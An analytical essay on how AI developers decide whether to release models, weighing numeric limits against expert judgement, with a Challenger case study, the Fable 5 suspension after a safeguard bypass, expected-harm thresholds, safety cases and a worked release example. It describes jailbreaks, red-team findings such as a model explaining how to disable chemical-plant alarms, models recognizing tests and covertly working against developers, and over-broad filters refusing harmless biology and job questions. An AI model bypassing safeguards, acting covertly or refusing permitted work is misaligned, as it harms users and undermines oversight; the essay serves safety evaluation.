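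Developers can also still use judgement when a test fails. Once Opus 4.6 had saturated the research tasks, a rule based on them would have required Anthropic to treat every later model as dangerous or drop the rule. Anthropic surveyed its staff instead, which still gave it some evidence, even if the survey was poorly designed.

That survey, in which Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, also illustrates how motivated reasoning can enter a judgement without anyone being dishonest. People tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, and most people who decide on a release would like it to go ahead.

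An overall judgement also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards. If a company releases a model that missed its refusal target, critics can ask who waived the target. But directors who weighed everything and turned out to be wrong can say, perhaps truthfully, that the decision was difficult and they did their best.

### Formulas against experts in other fields

Psychologists have been comparing rules with expert judgement for decades. They call a prediction mechanical if a formula or fixed procedure combines the evidence, and clinical if a person does. To predict which patients will return within a year, for example, a hospital could add up points for age, diagnosis and previous admissions, or ask a psychiatrist who has read the same notes.

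*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour that compared predictions made by human judgement (clinical) with predictions made by formula (mechanical). On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical predictions were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The advantage of formulas held across tasks, types of judge and levels of experience. Clinical predictions did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews.

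The gap was larger in a later analysis of hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covered 17 studies in which experts had at least as much information as the formulas. Using a formula improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%.

Experts seem to predict less well than formulas in large part because they are inconsistent. An expert may give more weight to test scores for one candidate and to past achievements for the next. According to the earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues review, these shifts usually make predictions worse, though some might reflect real insight. Even a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements tends to outperform the expert, because it applies the expert's usual weights every time. People are good at collecting information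 but weaker at combining it.

These findings carry over only partly to AI releases. Researchers can check a hiring formula against managers' later ratings of thousands of employees. But a developer releases only a few major models a year, each different from the last, and there have been hardly any catastrophes from which to estimate a formula's weights. Suppose one release rule leads to a catastrophe once in 1,000 releases and another once in 200. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in 50 releases is about 95% under the first rule and 78% under the second. Fifty releases without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence of which rule the developer had used, let alone of whether a panel of experts would have done better. The 10% and 50% figures should not be applied to catastrophic risks.

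They are more relevant to common failures, such as disallowed content or refusals of harmless requests. A developer can observe thousands of these soon after release, so it could predict their frequency using both a panel and a formula, then check which was more accurate.

The finding about inconsistency probably applies more widely, because a developer can test for it without waiting for a disaster. It could give its directors 100 invented files, with ten repeated under different model names, and check whether the directors make the same decision both times. It could also fit a formula to their decisions and ask them to explain any later departure from it. The formula would still miss a danger that was not among its inputs.

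### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal.

There had been signs that cold weather made the seals less reliable. Extracts from the official inquiry, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), report heat damage to O-rings on 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above, and on every launch below that temperature. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned about the cold. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected the engineers' calls for a delay.

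The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Thiokol first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers then reversed this advice, although the engineers still opposed the launch. The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

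A fixed limit of 53°F that nobody could waive would have prevented the launch. But NASA already had formal restrictions, and they did not work. After a seal failed in 1985, the manager of the booster project imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop further flights until someone dealt with the problem, but he then waived it for six launches in a row. The senior officials did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers.

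According to the Presidential Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. When tests and flights showed that it did, they increased the amount of damage they would accept. A rule that allowed no damage would have grounded the shuttle after its second flight, in November 1981, until somebody fixed the joint. Nobody in management proposed such a rule, presumably in part because grounding the shuttle would have been expensive.

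The organisational lessons apply well to AI releases. A developer that relies on judgement needs a way for testers' objections to reach the people who decide, even if a manager in between disagrees. One that relies on a rule should not let the person running the project waive it alone, and should report every waiver to the people who approve the release.

The technical comparison is weaker. Thiokol's engineers could examine O-rings from earlier flights, and they had a physical explanation of what might go wrong. AI developers also have near misses to study, but they often know much less about how a harmless failure could become a catastrophic one. Challenger is also famous because it ended in disaster. No commission investigates launches in which managers overruled engineers and nothing went wrong, so the case can't show how often overruling them is a mistake.

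### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, went to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5. According to the launch announcement, outside participants in a paid search for weaknesses had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In another test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester added 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

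Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

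The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several less capable models could produce the same results. The government had just suspended Anthropic's product, so the company's account needs independent support. Anthropic reports that the government's AI testing centre rated both the old and the new safeguards as extremely strong. Techzine, a trade publication, also considered the bypass minor and the government's response excessive, but admitted that it knew very little about the details.

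On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had allowed for this kind of discovery when it decided to release the model. It said at launch that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make serious ones slow and costly to find. The disagreement was about how much a narrow bypass mattered. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) observes that the episode highlighted the lack of a consistent regulatory framework. A developer can therefore meet its own criteria, numeric or otherwise, and find within days that a government is applying a different standard.

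It is difficult to write a simple rule that would have settled the matter. If developers had to withdraw a model after any bypass, they could hardly release anything new, as Anthropic argued, but a rule that applied only to universal jailbreaks would not cover a narrow one that helped people attack power stations. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. The proposal Anthropic published in June did not include weights for combining the four scores, so somebody would still have to judge, for example, whether a powerful but obscure method is worse than a weak but well-known one.

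Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This was a sensible repair, but Goodhart's law applies to the figure. It measures success against the technique the filter was trained to stop, so it is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported yet. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which the figure does not measure.

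Harmless users had been paying a similar cost since the launch. Anthropic described its original safeguards as stricter than would be ideal and reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average conceals an uneven burden. Someone planning a holiday would probably never notice the filters, but Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions, so a nurse who wanted help with a blood test would usually get an answer from the weaker model. (This is at least better than a refusal.)

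On 7 August, Anthropic announced narrower biology filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced diversions to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, while the filters still generally caught harmful requests and research with both good and bad uses. If that is right, Anthropic later considered about 17 of every 20 previously diverted requests safe enough for Fable 5 to answer. Professional virologists and drug developers still had to use the weaker model or apply for special access. Anthropic argued that waiting for better filters would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so its choice gave most users the model sooner, while people with questions about biology bore the drawbacks of the broader filters.

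### How much risk is acceptable, and to whom

People can agree on every estimate of a model's risks and still disagree about releasing it. Suppose a new model would save each of ten million users an hour a month, and everyone accepts that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1. One person might think the saved time justifies that risk, while another might reject any avoidable chance of mass death for the sake of convenience. Further testing would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the size of the risk and differ over whether it is acceptable.

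A developer that sets a numeric limit answers this question once, in advance, while a panel of directors answers it each time it meets. A limit may be more consistent and a panel more flexible, but neither gives the people affected a reason to accept the answer.

Many of those people are not customers. In this example, the users save time and the developer earns money, while the victims may never have heard of the model. Newman and colleagues argue that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough when the risks fall on everyone. They compare AI with food and medicines, where independent institutions decide how much risk to tolerate and enforce the limits. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check compliance, and they doubt that industry groups can be independent when the leading developers provide almost all their funding. Techzine raises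 a related concern that the proposed jailbreak scale could let Anthropic shape rules that its competitors would have to follow.

An independent body would have a better claim to represent the public, but its members would also have to decide how many lives to risk for how much benefit. They might be cautious because the public blames regulators more for accidents than for delays, or lenient because a government wants its companies to stay ahead. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that the order of 12 June did not meet that standard.

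Even a fair national process would leave out many of the people affected. A hospital in Nairobi could lose a useful tool because of a US government order, or suffer a cyberattack carried out with a model the US government had approved, and it would have had no say in either decision.

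## Combining numeric limits with judgement

A developer can use numeric limits for the parts of a release decision that it can measure and judgement for the rest. It must then decide which prevails when they conflict, and what happens when the people judging cannot reach a conclusion.

### Minimums that judgement cannot waive

A simple way to combine the two is to release a model only if it meets every numeric minimum and the directors approve it, so the directors can be stricter than the numbers require but not more lenient. Under this rule, they could have held Heron back because of the five-part trick, but they could not have released the version that declined only 976 requests, even though most of its failures were rude limericks.

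Suppose 10% of unacceptably dangerous models pass the refusal test by luck, and the directors wrongly approve 20% of such models. If the two errors are independent, 2% of these models get through both checks. But directors who have just read that a model passed may review it less carefully. If they approve everything that passes, 10% get through, the same as with no review. They can guard against this by reading the red team's findings and writing down their own view of the model before they see the scores.

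Requiring both a passing test result and the directors' approval also delays more acceptable models. If 95% of them pass and the directors approve 90% of those, the developer delays about one in seven.

If nobody can waive a minimum score, a team that misses it has a reason to dispute the test results. A team whose model falls four requests short may argue that the grader mislabelled five, and it may be right. But if the team rechecks only the failures, it will find only the errors that hurt its score. Anthropic made this mistake when it followed up only the worrying answers in its survey. The developer should have somebody who doesn't know the model's score relabel a sample of both passes and failures.

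A minimum score based only on final answers may miss the important failures of models that act through tools. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing release measures to suit the use. They emphasize measures of the process, such as how often an agent breaks a constraint before reaching its result.

### Scores that trigger a review

At OpenAI and Meta, a high capability score leads to a review rather than deciding whether the model is released. Under OpenAI's policy, if the review concludes that a model has reached the High capability threshold, the company does not deploy it until people judge that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development.

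A trigger can be set so high that a dangerous model never gets a review, or so low that every new model gets one, as happens with a saturated test. After approving ten models in a row, reviewers may read the eleventh file less carefully.

The developer also needs a default for reviews that end in doubt. OpenAI has one for its training runs and internal tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors alert staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule combines a numeric time limit with a judgement about the alert. A developer could apply the same default to releases by withholding a model until reviewers conclude that its risks are acceptable.

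This kind of rule can fail if staff get into the habit of dismissing alerts. If only one alert in 200 is real, someone who dismisses every alert will be right 99.5% of the time and miss every real one. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI tests its monitoring systems against simulated incidents. A developer could test its staff the same way, by planting simulated incidents among the alerts and counting how many the staff catch.

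### Safety margins and the EU's code of practice

A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a measured result and its limit. A developer can create one by comparing the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, rather than the measured rate itself, with the limit. This margin allows only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for a test that failed to bring out a model's full ability or for attackers who learn to get around a filter.

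The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers margins as part of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one might contain. METR based the example mainly on the code's safety chapter, but warns that it may not fully comply with the code and is not METR's recommendation.

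In the draft, a developer divides each serious risk into tiers according to what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond its current models. It lists the safeguards each tier requires, explains how it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and estimates when its models will reach higher tiers. It applies safety margins that depend on how uncertain it is, and goes ahead only if it considers each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It does a full assessment before putting a model on the market and, for its most capable models, usually every six months afterwards.

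According to METR, the code does not prescribe the tiers in the draft or the safeguards that go with them. Each developer writes its own criteria, so two developers could both follow the code while accepting quite different levels of risk.

One of METR's sample tiers begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose a model manages five-hour challenges in testing. If the developer is confident that better tools could extend this by no more than half, it should allow for 7.5 hours, and the model stays below the tier. If better tools might double the figure, the developer should allow for ten hours and treat the model as having reached the tier.

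This gives an overconfident team a narrower margin than a careful team. A developer can reduce the problem by starting with a wide margin and narrowing it only when it has evidence, such as a record of how much its earlier models improved after release.

### Deriving limits from expected harm

All these combinations need limits, and companies have published little justification for the ones they use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds for all developers. The companies' cybersecurity thresholds currently measure different things. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause. Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0, which is consistent with the company's statement that the policy did not require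 it to restrict Mythos Preview.

Anterola and colleagues convert these thresholds into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack,

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm per success. They calculate this with and without AI, subtract one from the other, and add up the differences for all kinds of attack. They then multiply the total by *s*, which represents the form of release. For a hosted service open to the public, *s* is 1. It is lower for restricted access, and it can be higher than 1 for downloadable weights, because people can remove their safeguards.

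In an invented example, criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $100 million a year. With a new model, they attempt 15,000 attacks and 3% succeed, so the expected harm rises to $225 million, an increase of $125 million. If *s* is 0.1 under restricted access, the model adds $12.5 million instead.

Small improvements can have a large effect on *P* when an attack has several steps that must all succeed. If each of four steps works half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If a model raises each step's chance of success to 70%, the attack succeeds 24% of the time.

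For the real calculation, Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They based the model's abilities on Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. They compared the added harm with $1 billion, the level of damage at which a risk counts as catastrophic under California's law.

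| Form of release | Result for added harm per year |
| --- | --- |
| Downloadable weights | Can exceed the harm from a public service |
| Public hosted service | Above $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime estimates |
| Trusted users only | Below $1 billion if effective exposure is at most about 1.5% of a public service's |
| Internal use only | Much closer to the acceptable range |

The 1.5% figure implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. If the true cost of cybercrime were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the added harm would still be about $13 billion, and trusted access could have up to about 7.5% of the exposure of public access. The conclusion about public access is therefore less sensitive to the estimate of cybercrime's cost than the conclusion about trusted access.

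All of these results depend on attack volumes, success rates and values of *s* that the researchers assumed and describe as illustrative. Nobody has measured how much harm restricting access prevents. To check a claim of 1.5%, an auditor would need to know how often false identities pass the developer's checks, how often users evade its monitoring, and how easily someone could steal an account or the weights.

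The $1 billion benchmark is also an imperfect fit, because California's figure applies to a single incident, while the researchers add up a year of attacks. Fifty thousand frauds costing $20,000 each would reach it without any one of them being a catastrophe. The benchmark is only 0.2% of the assumed $500 billion, so a tool that made cybercrime very slightly worse would exceed it. The formula also has no separate term for attacks that defenders prevent with the same model, although Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software maintainers so that they could prevent attacks.

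Anterola and colleagues also propose a capability trigger that does not rely on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a fixed number of attempts. Fixing the budget is important because models do better with more computing. To keep one lucky run from setting off the trigger, the rule requires the lower confidence bound on the success rate to exceed zero. But with the method they specify, any success puts the bound above zero. One completion in ten attempts gives a bound of about 0.25%. If the bound had to exceed 1%, setting off the trigger would take two completions in ten attempts.

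For biological risks, the researchers found too little evidence to support any number. The method still helped identify which evidence is missing, but a developer deciding whether to release a model that knows a lot about viruses cannot get a limit from it. For automated AI research, they proposed watching for models that break the existing trend in AI progress instead of using expected harm.

A threshold of this kind identifies models and forms of release that need more scrutiny. It is not presented as a release rule, and the company still has to assess its safeguards and decide whether to release the model.

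### Staged release and limits for pausing

Because exposure depends on the form of release, a developer can start with a few users and expand if nothing goes wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI described different safeguards for each stage of a model's development and release. During research, it keeps models in isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether they act as intended and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protections against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

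A stage limits harm only if the developer is prepared to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies with conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient. Anterola and colleagues report that, of the 12 policies METR compared, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

Numeric limits can make a pause more likely. A developer might commit to suspending a trial if reviewers confirm more than two severe misuses in any week, or if the failure rate in real use is twice the rate in testing. People still have to judge what counts as severe and whether the trial can resume. If the developer chooses the limit only after an incident, a few misuses probably won't seem enough to justify disappointing its customers.

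A small trial, like a small refusal test, can miss a rare failure, and early users tend to be better behaved than later ones. A limit that triggers withdrawal is no use once people have downloaded a model's weights, so a developer that plans to publish them should treat any hosted stage as its last chance to decide against it.

### Claims, evidence and doubts in a safety case

A safety case combines the numbers and judgements in one written argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries used them first. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

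The argument starts with a main claim, such as "Heron is acceptably safe to offer to the public as a hosted service." The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and gives the evidence for each and the reasons to doubt it. An argument based on Heron's file might look like the following.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heron declines nearly all harmful requests | It declined 985 of 1,000 | Each request was a single message |
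| Heron knows too little biology to be dangerous | It scored 61 out of 100 | Better tools might raise the score |
| Testers have found the serious ways around its safeguards | Three weeks of red teaming | They found the five-part trick in the last week |
| The developer would notice misuse and stop it | No incidents in a month with 40 partners | None of the partners was trying to hide anything |

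The claim about red teaming does not hold up, and a higher refusal rate would not make up for that, though it might in a combined score. The developer can also use the table to decide what to do next. Testing more single-message requests would add little, but another month of red teaming would address the weakest claim.

An argument can be weaker than any of its parts. If the conclusion depends on four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, there is only an 81% chance that all four are true. The list of claims may also be incomplete. This table would not reveal that Heron reads people's private files while working for them, because nobody thought to include a claim about it. The people who write a safety case also usually want the model to be released, which can bias their reasoning.

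### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. OpenAI would like this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

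OpenAI's training safety rules combine automatic limits with several people's judgement, according to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The team running the training has to respond. The argument then goes to the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected training takes effect immediately. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

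The written dissent should help counter the bias of people who want the model to go ahead, because someone has the job of finding fault. Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder to approve a run despite serious doubts, but all three are in senior management and may feel the same commercial pressure. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues for extending the veto to the board and technical staff. He thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully adopted the guidelines, but that they would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

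The guidelines also call for specific thresholds that block a run, based on how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. A numeric limit is useful here because a model that recognizes its tests makes every other result less reliable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they are evidence of its intentions but not yet of how well the rules work.

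### What outside reviewers may see

An outside reviewer who sees only the finished argument can check its logic but not its evidence. In METR's draft based on the EU code, the developer gives independent evaluators the most capable versions of its model, including versions with minimal safeguards, along with records of the model's reasoning. The draft exempts models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

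OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, show more concretely what such access involves. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims the assessors will examine: that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These are much like the claims in a safety case, except that outsiders will test them.

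Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

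Critics consider the access too narrow. In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee who wanted to report that a manager had ended testing early might therefore well stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

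These assessments focus on training and internal use, so they do not directly check decisions to release a model. Someone reviewing a release would also need the test prompts, the graders' labels, the log of red-team findings and any dissenting opinions.

### One release under a combined procedure

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model called Egret to the public as a hosted service that accepts text and speech. Before testing starts, the developer records the source of the test prompts, the graders, the version of Egret it will test and the following limits.

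| Measure | Limit | If Egret misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 harmful requests, each in text and in speech | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate below 2% for both | No release until a new version passes on unused prompts |
| 2,000 harmless requests, half of them spoken | At most 60 refusals | Same |
| Gap in failure rate between speech and text | Whole 95% confidence interval within 0.75 percentage points | Same |
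| Estimated chance that the next red-team finding is of a new kind | At most 3% | Two more weeks of testing, with new testers |
| Severe findings that testers cannot explain | None | A panel decides |

The developer also writes down the panel's rules. None of its three members is responsible for the launch date. Each writes an opinion before they meet, and Egret is released to the public only if all three approve. They may choose a smaller release but cannot waive any of the other limits.

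Egret fails on 36 of the harmful requests in text (1.2%) and 45 in speech (1.5%). The upper bounds are about 1.6% and 1.9%, so it passes. With 48 failures in speech, the upper bound would have been over the limit, although the measured rate would have been only 1.6%. Egret fails on 30 requests in both forms, 6 only in text and 15 only in speech. The gap between speech and text is therefore 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from almost zero to 0.6, and Egret meets the parity limit. It refuses 46 harmless requests (2.3%).

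The red team has recorded 500 findings for this version, and nine kinds of failure have appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 9/500, or 1.8%, which is below the limit.

A program could do all of these calculations, but people chose the limits and the prompts, and testers had to decide which of the 500 findings were of the same kind. The results are only as reliable as those judgements, so the developer needs to record them before anyone knows which choice would help Egret pass.

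In the last week, a tester posing as a maintenance engineer talks to Egret for 20 minutes, and it explains how to disable the alarms at a chemical plant. The testers repeat the conversation 40 times without getting the instructions again, and they cannot work out why Egret gave them. The refusal test could not have revealed this failure because it used single requests. Kumari reports that an Anthropic paper of November 2026 criticized single-prompt tests and refusal rates for this reason, and called for tests that track a model's behaviour throughout a conversation.

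Forty attempts without a repeat put the upper bound on the success rate at about 7%, so the conversation might still work as often as one time in 14. The panel still has to judge how much harm the instructions could do, how likely a criminal is to find the same approach, and whether the unknown cause could lead to other failures.

One member thinks the instructions are no worse than a textbook. The panel asks a plant engineer, who says that textbooks do not give the order of the steps and that the instructions would work. Two members would now accept a public release with a new filter for long conversations about industrial equipment. The third vetoes it until somebody has tested the filter. They agree to release Egret to 50 companies whose identities the developer has checked, and to pause this trial if the failure happens even once.

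The filter changes Egret, so the developer repeats the tests with unused prompts. Egret now refuses 68 of 2,000 harmless requests, mostly from people asking about factory jobs. This is over the limit of 60. All three panel members think the protection is worth the extra refusals, but they cannot waive the limit. The engineers narrow the filter, and in another round of tests Egret refuses 51 harmless requests and meets the other numeric limits.

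Testers then try 3,000 variations of the engineer's conversation against the narrower filter, and none works. If the variations are independent, the upper bound on the success rate for conversations like these falls to about 0.1%. The member who vetoed the release still has to decide whether the variations resemble what a real attacker would try.
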